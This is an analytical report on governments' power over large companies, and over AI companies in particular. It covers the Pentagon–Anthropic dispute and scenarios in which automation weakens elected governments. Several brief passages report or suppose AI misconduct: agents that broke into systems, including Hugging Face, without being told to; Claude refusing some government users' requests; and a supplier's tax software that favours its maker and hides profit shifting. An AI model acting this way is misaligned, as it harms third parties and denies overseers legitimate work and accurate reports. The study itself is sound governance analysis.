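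### Disney's district and Starbase

Florida took back power from a company much faster. In 1967 its legislature created a special district of about 25,000 acres around the future Walt Disney World. The district could build roads, run a fire service, issue bonds and set its own building rules. Landowners elected its board with one vote per acre, so Disney chose the members.

In 2022 Disney criticised a state law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Within weeks, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law to dissolve the district. But the district had about $1 billion of debt, which could have fallen on local taxpayers, so in February 2023 the state kept the district and gave the governor the power to appoint its board. Just before losing control, the old board had signed agreements that limited what its successors could do, one of them potentially until 21 years after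 the death of the last living descendant of King Charles III. The legislature intervened, and Disney accepted in a 2024 settlement that the agreements were void. The state-appointed board remains in charge and has since approved a plan under which Disney could invest up to $17 billion.

Florida's action shows that a company's delegated power can be weak when its home state granted it. But it is a poor model of public control, because DeSantis was openly responding to the company's political speech. A governor could use the same power to punish a company for objecting to something much worse.

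SpaceX recently gained local power in Texas. In May 2025, residents around its launch site voted 212 to 6 to create a city called Starbase. It had about 500 inhabitants, most of whom worked for SpaceX or lived with someone who did. The first mayor, a SpaceX vice-president, ran unopposed. Starbase has only the powers that Texas law gives small cities, and the legislature can change them. The vote is more interesting as an example of formal democracy under a dominant employer, where the result required no fraud because nearly every voter's income depended on the company.

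### What carries over to AI companies

Companies ruled weak or distant countries, while their home states remained strong enough to end their privileges. This history seems reassuring if an American AI company wanted to rule the United States. A court order would reach the company in minutes, whereas letters from home took months to reach India.

Britain was the East India Company's home, but it also had its own tax revenue, navy and civil service, so Parliament could act against the Company even though ministers liked receiving its money. The nawab lived in the same province as the Company's officials, but this did not help him once he depended on them for money and soldiers. A government that depended on AI companies for its revenue, advice and weapons would be in the nawab's position, even if those companies were based in its own capital.

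Countries that buy their AI from abroad could be the first to come under corporate rule, and they would have less reason to hope that the companies' home government would rescue them. When Britain took power from the East India Company, it kept it, and Indians did not govern their country again until 1947.

Charters gave Parliament another advantage. From 1793, it renewed the Company's privileges for twenty years at a time, so they would have lapsed in 1813 and 1833 if Parliament had done nothing. American companies normally exist indefinitely, so a legislature that wanted to limit an AI company would have to pass a new law, which the company would only need to block.

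History also suggests that states recover power slowly, usually after a financial failure or a war, though there are exceptions. In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its rule over a vast part of Canada for £300,000 and some land, and Florida took over the board of Disney's special district in less than a year. In both cases the government was already much stronger than the company. All the old company-states eventually lost their powers, but that is weak evidence about a period in which companies might be growing stronger, because there were only a few company-states and they existed while European states were gaining strength.

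A financial crisis could still give a government an opportunity like the one in 1772. A company with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's might need public help if its revenue fell, and the government could then demand access to the company's systems or a say in how it runs them. The government would lose this opportunity if automation made the companies so profitable that they never needed a loan. An automated force would also be unlikely to mutiny as the East India Company's soldiers did in 1857.

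The greatest difference is how quickly the state would have to act. Britain could take 85 years to recover control because the Company governed India and had only limited influence over Parliament. If a company ruled its home country, the legislature trying to recover power would already be under the company's influence and could become more dependent on it with each year of delay.

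## How governments override companies, and who has won recent contests

Britain took 85 years to take back the East India Company's powers, but a modern government can sometimes stop a company within days. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history. The US government once took nearly a decade to break up a telephone monopoly. Governments move fastest when they control something the company needs immediately, and slowest when they first have to prove in court that the company broke the law.

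### Fast powers and slow ones

A government can withhold a licence almost instantly. In April 2025 US officials told the chipmaker Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for chips it could no longer sell. Four months later the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. But this power works only where the law already requires permission. Congress has passed no law requiring a licence to train an AI model, so officials would have to find something else an AI company needs permission to do, such as exporting its products.

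Blocking a service is nearly as fast. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Blocking is harder when the company refuses to cooperate, because internet providers then have to block the service themselves, and users can often get around the block.

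A government can also stop buying from a company as soon as it has another supplier. This may do little harm to a company with many private customers, unless the government makes its other contractors stop buying too.

Fines and antitrust cases take much longer because the company can dispute each step. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. The US government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. An AI company could train many generations of models during a case of that length.

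The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the first ones arrived within weeks, though the company had already started work. It is much less certain that a president could use the Act to make an unwilling AI company retrain a model or sell it on terms the company rejects. Courts have also limited what presidents can do in an emergency. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

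Owning a stake in a company can give a government influence over it, but not every stake does. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded in grants. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. By contrast, the "golden share" it had obtained in US Steel two months earlier carries no right to profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let officials stop it from selling its compute or moving its models overseas, at almost no public expense.

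Full nationalisation can be quick if a legislature is willing, and ministers may not need to own a company to run it. On one Saturday in April 2025, the British Parliament met and passed a law that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was planning to close its blast furnaces. Price is a bigger obstacle with AI companies. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so buying all of it would have cost about a third of a year's federal receipts.

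Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US would bring frontier AI under a government project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to rely mainly on contracts and joint ventures, with companies still doing much of the work. This has not happened so far.

Cutting off a company's electricity would be the most drastic step short of using force. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) suggests that a state could do this, or threaten to, because AI companies often depend on state-owned grids. In the United States, however, private companies own most of the grid, and officials would need legal grounds to make them disconnect a customer. A shutoff would also deprive everyone who relied on the company's AI, possibly including the agency that gave the order.

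### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The best recent test of these powers is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic took in about $200 million every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026, so losing the agreement alone would not have hurt it much.

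Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself. The company allowed many other military uses, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI would change surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

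On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

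Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

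The Pentagon then issued formal designations, dated 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal, although two days earlier he had signed a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially far more damaging to Anthropic than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

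### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck most of them down on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no good reason to believe Anthropic would do this. By then the government had stopped claiming that the company could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. Instead, the government cited its distrust of the company, which Michael's memo had linked to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" public statements.

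Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

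On 25 September, the appeals court reached a different result under the second law, a 2018 act that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They held that the company's motives did not matter because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

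Katsas and Rao thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and rejected the claim that it was punishing the company for its views on AI regulation. They acknowledged the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before issuing the designation but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). They thought the president and the defence secretary should decide how to weigh the risk of unsafe AI against the risk of AI that failed in battle.

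The two courts also interpreted similar evidence differently. The majority in Washington cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

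Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued in dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the legal definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the printed wording would support the majority.

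The majority's reasoning could affect every AI supplier. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, so a future defence secretary could apply the same argument to any of them.

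The rulings concern different laws, so they do not formally contradict each other. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor.

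On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

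### Who was overriding whom

The administration saw Anthropic as a company trying to set policy for an elected government, and Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more carefully that decisions about war should remain with officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a vital technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. This concern would be much stronger if the military had only one possible supplier, because a military that could not fight without Claude would have to accept Anthropic's terms.

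Anthropic's supporters thought the government was punishing a supplier for its terms. Companies routinely restrict how customers use their products, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in military decisions, but Lin found that this referred to an offer to consider exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called and asked. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main rivals, filed a brief supporting it.

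Each account fits a different part of the dispute. The Pentagon had good reason to refuse to buy a product with limits it disliked, and the D.C. ruling mostly protects that choice. But the ban on use by agencies with no military role and the boycott by contractors went much further than a change of supplier required. A government that can do this to a company for arguing in public could also threaten companies with the same treatment to make them help with illegal surveillance.

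The courts let the Pentagon remove Anthropic from its systems but stopped the administration from cutting the company off from the rest of the economy. Congress had not enacted either of the disputed limits, so a contract negotiation largely determined whether the military could use Claude for purposes that many voters might oppose. If Congress had written the limits into law, "all lawful uses" would have excluded the prohibited uses, and Anthropic would not have needed to insist on the limits in its contract.

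The dispute is strong evidence that the US government has not become ceremonial, since it could remove a leading AI supplier and still had others. But it did not get Anthropic to change its terms. Officials could also do without Anthropic's older models more easily than its newest one. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, senior White House officials discussed cooperation with Amodei on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

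### Ant, Alibaba and X

China has shown how quickly a state can act when regulators and courts answer to the same party. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulation in a speech. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion by selling shares. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day.

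They then turned to Alibaba itself. An antitrust investigation that began on 24 December ended in April 2021 with a fine of 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, or 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China. Alibaba did not contest it. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, which had still not gone public. Alibaba lost about 80% of its market value in the two years after the speech, partly because of competition and a weak economy. The government later seems to have decided that it needed confident entrepreneurs, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders.

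The Chinese state decisively won this contest with its richest companies, but Chinese citizens gained no additional control over either. Officials who can override companies have real authority, whether or not the public can remove them.

Brazil, a democracy, overrode a foreign company with much less economic damage. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge investigating attacks on Brazilian democracy, ordered Elon Musk's social network X to remove certain accounts. X refused, calling the orders censorship, and closed its Brazilian office, although Brazilian law requires such companies to have a local representative. On 30 August Moraes had X blocked nationwide, and three days later five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld his decision.

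Moraes had frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's internet provider, to collect X's fines. Starlink first said it would not block X while the accounts remained frozen, but gave way within days. X eventually named a representative, blocked the user accounts as ordered and paid 28.6 million reais, about $5 million, in fines. It came back on 8 October, 39 days after the order to block it. Critics objected that one judge had investigated, issued the orders and punished the company for ignoring them.

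Brazil could hold out longer than X. Millions of Brazilians soon joined other social networks, and no government office needed X to pay pensions or run a hospital. A judge would have found it much harder to block a company whose AI did that work, because the public would have blamed the court for the disruption.

### When another government takes the company's side

The US Congress has also overridden a powerful foreign company, though President Trump delayed the result. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok shut down for less than a day, and Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. A deal that left ByteDance with less than 20% of the American business closed in January 2026, a year after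 the original deadline.

Countries that impose strict rules on American companies may end up opposing the American government too. In 2024 Canada passed a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. The companies would have owed about $2 billion. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop it. If the test is whether a government can tax companies at a rate they have not chosen, Canada failed, although the pressure came from Washington.

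The European Union (EU) has been less willing to give in to such pressure. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, it fined X €120 million for breaking its transparency rules. Within three weeks, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most closely associated with those rules, from entering the United States. The EU did not withdraw the fine. It has more bargaining power than Canada because its market is much larger and less of its trade depends on the United States.

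### New powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier AI companies build. Developers of new models have had to meet the Act's rules since August 2025, while models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, but it can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

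Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent pace of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times what California can charge for a violation of its AI law. Even so, the company would take in that much in about 11 days. Withdrawal from a market of 450 million people would be far more serious. These powers are too new to judge how well they work, since the EU's cases against Google and X took years.

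Investigations of the AI companies are at an early stage elsewhere too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed at the end of September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Australia is holding an inquiry into an intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

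An investigation can produce documents and testimony, but the company may carry on unchanged until the investigation ends. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive act. It normally obtains an order governing the company's conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

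Criminal law does not fit the intrusions well either. The main US computer crime law punishes people who intentionally enter systems without permission, while the companies' agents broke into systems that no employee had told them to attack. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company had the necessary intent. Governments might do better with a rule that made companies responsible for damage their agents cause, without requiring victims to prove intent.

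### The record so far

The table lists the main contests, with times measured from the government's first formal step unless it states otherwise.

| Contest | Means | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Ant | Suspension of its share sale | Ant stayed off the market and Ma gave up control | 10 days from Ma's speech to suspension, 26 months to the change of control |
| China and Alibaba | Antitrust fine | Alibaba paid $2.8 billion | Three and a half months |
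| Italy and OpenAI | Order to stop processing data | OpenAI added safeguards and returned | Four weeks |
| Brazil and X | Blocking | X obeyed the court's orders | 39 days |
| United States and TikTok | Law forcing a sale | ByteDance gave up majority ownership, a year late | 21 months |
| EU and X | Fine | €120 million | Two years |
| Canada and American technology companies | 3% tax | Canada dropped it under US pressure | A year after it became law |
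| Pentagon and Anthropic | Exclusion from military contracts | Upheld, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | Four days from announcement to designation, almost seven months to the ruling |
| Trump administration and Anthropic | Government-wide ban and contractor boycott | Lin blocked both | Four weeks to the first injunction, six months to the final ruling |

Governments won most of these contests and clearly lost two, one of them because the government's own courts ruled against it. The methods that worked within weeks did not require officials to prove a violation in a long trial. But the companies that gave in fastest usually provided something the government could do without, at least for a while.

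The table makes governments look stronger than they are, because it leaves out disputes they never started. Suppose a government disagrees with AI companies on 100 questions but acts on only the 10 it expects to win, and wins 8. A list of its contests would show a success rate of 80%, though it overrode the companies on 8% of the questions. The other 90 would leave little public evidence. A minister might decide against a tax after a private conversation about where a company will build its next data centre. An official might never propose a rule because her department relies on the company that would have to follow it.

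Some contests never happen because a company expects to lose and changes its plans before officials act. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is more common than officials holding back because they expect to lose. Proposals that officials drafted and then abandoned would be more informative, especially if their reasons for dropping them became public. If governments grew more dependent on AI companies, officials might start fewer contests and still win most of them.

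## Would elected governments keep authority under extreme automation?

Governments have won most of their recent contests with technology companies, but they relied on people to issue and enforce their orders. Officials drafted the orders, judges upheld them, and engineers at internet providers blocked websites. Under extreme automation, AI systems from a few companies would do most of this work.

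Elected governments might keep their authority with little change. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note on what might follow once someone builds AI as capable as people, includes an outcome in which existing governments cope without difficulty. In that outcome, though, bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. Extreme automation assumes that AI has overcome those bottlenecks, so elected governments would need some other source of strength.

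### The law behind every company

An AI company owns its data centres because courts recognise its title to them, and its customers pay partly because courts enforce contracts. A government can change property and contract law, dissolve the company or release customers from their debts to it. A company that destroyed the legal order would therefore put its own wealth at risk.

But laws work only as long as people or machines apply them. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, the economist Samuel Hammond described property rights and the rule of law as recent inventions that are not natural. An AI company also needs the courts less than most businesses do, because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A bank, by contrast, is ruined if it cannot enforce its loans. A company that ruled from behind a parliament would keep the law and use the courts to settle disputes with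 suppliers and shareholders, but it would make sure that no hostile bill passed. Companies' dependence on law is a good reason to expect parliaments to survive, but a weaker one to expect them to stay in charge.

States also have far more force than any company and could use it before they lose it, but it is hard to know when. A government can act more easily early on, but it then has little evidence to justify acting. By the time the evidence is clear, the company may run the systems that the government needs to act, and officials might discover this only when an order fails. However, the Pentagon moved against Anthropic on thin evidence, which suggests that some governments are more likely to act too early than too late.

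### Elections and machine speed

If AI made research ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain forty years of progress at the old pace, as if politicians elected in 1986 had stayed in power until 2026. Voters could not have given the government a mandate for most of its decisions, and by the next election it might be too late to reverse the results.

The usual reply is that democracies also govern through institutions that act faster than elections. A court can issue an injunction within days, and a central bank can act within hours. The decisions that matter most for a government's authority are also slower than research, and the government makes many of them itself, such as how quickly to replace tax inspectors or soldiers with automated systems. A legislature can require companies to get its approval before they deploy a powerful system, so that delay hurts the companies more than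 it hurts the public.

This reply is persuasive if a government can safely wait, but much weaker if a rival state is automating at full speed and ministers fear that each month of delay will leave their country behind.

### A stronger state or a weaker one

AI would also make governments better at their work. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses American tax audits as an example. The tax agency audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude automated system to check. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. The same ability would help a government tax large companies.

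Bullock and his co-authors take their framework from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society remain roughly in balance. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state an *absent Leviathan* if it is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, and a *despotic Leviathan* if it is too strong for society to restrain. Free countries stay in the corridor between the two because state and society keep growing stronger together.

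*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places real countries on these two scales. The United Kingdom and the United States end up inside the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores only about 3.2 for both state and society. These results match the book closely, but a language model may well have learned about the book in training, so the match does not independently confirm the book.

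Bullock and colleagues think that AI as capable as people could push a free country out of the corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak. Cheap monitoring could let a state enforce every rule it has. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, which human drivers constantly do without punishment. Automation could also concentrate decisions in a few hands at the top of an agency. But companies and individuals could use AI to build financial structures too intricate for officials to follow, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any regulator could track. Whether AI strengthens the state therefore depends partly on whether the state's ability to monitor activity improves faster than others' ability to conceal it.

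A ceremonial government is hard to place in this framework. Its police, courts and tax offices might work superbly, so it would not look like an absent Leviathan, and it might respect most civil liberties. But a supplier could control the state's new abilities. A government that doubled its capacity by renting it from a company would look stronger on the book's scale and could still be less able to tax that company. The framework measures how strong a state is, but this scenario also depends on who controls the systems that make it strong.

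### Hammond's techno-feudalism

Hammond had already described the weak-state outcome in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies exist because doing work in-house is often cheaper than finding, bargaining with and monitoring outsiders. Hammond thinks governments grow for similar reasons. As evidence, he cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso's study of the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor.

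AI should make monitoring even cheaper, but liberal constitutions restrict how governments may use it. Hammond imagines an almost perfect lie detector. The constitutional protection against self-incrimination would prevent an American court from forcing a defendant to take the test, but a private employer could secretly run it on a recording of someone's face. Businesses would also adopt AI faster than public agencies. He therefore expects private organisations to take over much of what governments do.

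His timeline for this "techno-feudalist" future assumes that the US government hardly reforms itself. In the early 2030s, tax revenue and audits decline as income moves from workers to owners, and as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. Courts are clogged, and cases move to private AI arbitrators. By the late 2030s, the government has outsourced so much that it consists of little more than contracts and could not build its own cloud computing system. In the 2040s, many cities reincorporate as company towns with guarded borders and their own security.

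Hammond offers Uber and Lyft as a small-scale precedent. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, and private platforms took over much of the screening of drivers. But in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. The city could still regulate the companies that had taken over most of the service, so public services could shrink a great deal without the government becoming ceremonial.

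Techno-feudalism also differs from company rule behind a parliament in that many lords compete for residents. Hammond doubts that such small jurisdictions would last. He argues that they would conquer one another, merge or sign treaties until something like a state reappeared. His feudal period may therefore be only a transition, and either voters or the most successful company could control the state that followed.

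How well ordinary people lived would depend on whether they could still threaten to punish their rulers or leave them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a machine that would rather steal from people than trade with them. People do best if they can punish theft, and next best if they can move to a rival machine that takes less. If they can do neither, a machine that plans for the long term still takes only part of their output, so that they keep producing. The comparison with companies is loose, and extreme automation weakens it further, because if people's work is worth almost nothing, a ruler loses little when they leave and has less reason to keep them productive.

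### Rivals and voters

An AI company that tried to take power from a weak government would probably also face opposition from other AI companies, banks, energy producers and military officers, who would all lose influence if one company came to rule. Suppose that three companies each value ruling the country at 100, living under an elected government at 40 and living under a rival at zero. If each has a one-in-three chance of winning a struggle for control, fighting has an expected value of only about 33, so all three prefer the elected government. A company that thinks its chance of winning is above 40% would prefer to fight, so competition protects a government best when no company is clearly ahead.

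The companies might also agree to share power, which would leave voters no better off. Littlejohn's *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* compares current AI politics with the Wars of the Roses, when English nobles with private armies fought over the crown. Their rivalry kept any one of them from ruling securely for long, but it did not make England democratic. Executives also have reason to be cautious, because AI systems they do not fully trust might turn on them. 80,000 Hours suggests that this fear could make people less willing to attempt a power grab.

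Voters can notice that companies are gaining power and vote against it, as many Americans did in 2026. AI might help them be heard more often. Bullock and colleagues discuss a "digital twin", an AI model of one citizen's political views that could answer consultations or even vote on her behalf. They suggest that a twin would be a reasonable proxy if it represented her correctly 99% of the time. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with several similar proposals, including AI that helps people turn everyday experience into clear arguments.

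A 1% error rate is harmless if the errors are random, but if they all favoured the company that built the twins, they could turn a win of 50.5% to 49.5% into a defeat by the same margin. Voters would also need to know that something was wrong, but a change in who controls a ministry's software is hard to see.

### Leaving the country

A company that dislikes a government's rules can threaten to leave. *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, predicted that information technology would let rich people and businesses escape taxes by choosing which jurisdiction to belong to. Burrows (2026) treats the book as a central techno-libertarian text that anticipated and advocated today's concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure.

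An AI company can move its models abroad almost at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in under half an hour. But the company would need enough chips and electricity there to run it, and large data centres take years to build. A country that hosts many of them has a strong bargaining position, at least until the company has built others elsewhere. Most countries host few, and for them the more serious threat is that the company will stop serving them.

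Governments can tax sales to their own residents wherever the seller is based, so a company that moved its headquarters would still owe the tax unless it stopped selling there. Governments can also agree not to undercut one another's tax rates. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, but in June 2025, under pressure from Washington, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Companies' threats to leave are therefore weakest when large countries act together, which those countries have found hard to do against American companies.

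### A tax on the company that collects the taxes

A hypothetical country collects $600 billion in taxes a year, or $50 billion a month. One AI company's systems process the returns, choose whom to audit and pay the refunds. Parliament votes for a tax expected to raise $20 billion a year from this company. The company announces that it will end its service on the day the tax takes effect.

The government now has to choose between enforcing the law and giving in. In the simplest version of Thompson's model, a threat to punish works only if carrying it out costs less than accepting the harm. Suppose the agency would fail to collect 40% of revenue, or $20 billion a month, without the company's systems until it found a replacement. If ministers count ten years of income from the new tax, the tax is worth $200 billion, and they could bear a disruption of ten months. If they look only as far as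 an election in two years, the tax is worth $40 billion, and they should give in unless they can replace the service within two months.

The table shows the longest disruption that would be worth bearing. It adds an agency that has kept enough of its own staff and software to limit the loss to 10% of revenue.

| | Agency loses 40% of revenue | Agency loses 10% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers count ten years of the tax | 10 months | 40 months |
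| Ministers count two years | 2 months | 8 months |

If a replacement took six months, short-sighted ministers would enforce the tax only if they had the backup. The figures overstate the danger a little, because the agency could collect some of the missing money later. They also leave out the company's losses. Carrying out its threat would end its fees and alarm every other customer, so it might be bluffing. But ministers who could not pay pensions for even one month might lose their majority before the gains from enforcing the tax exceeded the losses.

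A cleverer company could accept the tax without making a threat, then move 80% of its taxable profit to a subsidiary abroad, so that it paid $4 billion instead of $20 billion. A sound audit system might flag this, but the company built the one the government uses. The finance ministry's AI, which the company also supplied, could explain that taxes on mobile businesses often raise less than expected. Parliament's tax would still be law, but perhaps nobody would know why it raised so little.

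*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It identifies four things anyone in control needs, which the table applies to this tax.

| Requirement | Parliament keeps control if | It loses control if |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | It can close a loophole when the company finds one | The company's AI drafts every amendment |
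| Sensing, deciding and acting | Independent auditors can measure the profit, and officials can seize what the company owes | The agency sees only what the company's system reports |
| Enough capacity and time | The agency can take over before the treasury runs short of money | Replacing the system takes longer than the government can borrow |
| Parts that share the same aims | The software treats its maker like any other taxpayer | The software favours its maker |

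A government needs all four at once. Bullock and colleagues describe a field trial in which a model flagged companies as bogus, and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

Chin and colleagues also stress that control comes in levels. A parliament could lose the power to tax its supplier and still run schools, hospitals and the police as voters wished, so most people might not see it as ceremonial until it needed the tax revenue.

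### When the state absorbs the companies

A government that feared this future could take over the companies first. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project rests mainly on national security. He thought a private company could not protect such powerful technology from Chinese spies, and that Washington would not leave a start-up's chief executive in command of it once officials understood what it could do. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* adds that current laws appear to allow a takeover if officials treat the most capable AI as a military technology, and that officials could begin with informal monitoring and tighten it later. This may overestimate current law, since courts have limited emergency powers, but a frightened Congress could pass new laws quickly.

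Such a project would keep real authority inside the state, but not necessarily with elected representatives. During the Second World War, Congress funded the atomic bomb although few members knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, the elected vice-president, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A secret AI project could similarly answer to a handful of officials. It would also end the competition between suppliers that helps a government switch from one to another. If the project failed to keep its leaders in check, the country would move towards a despotic Leviathan.

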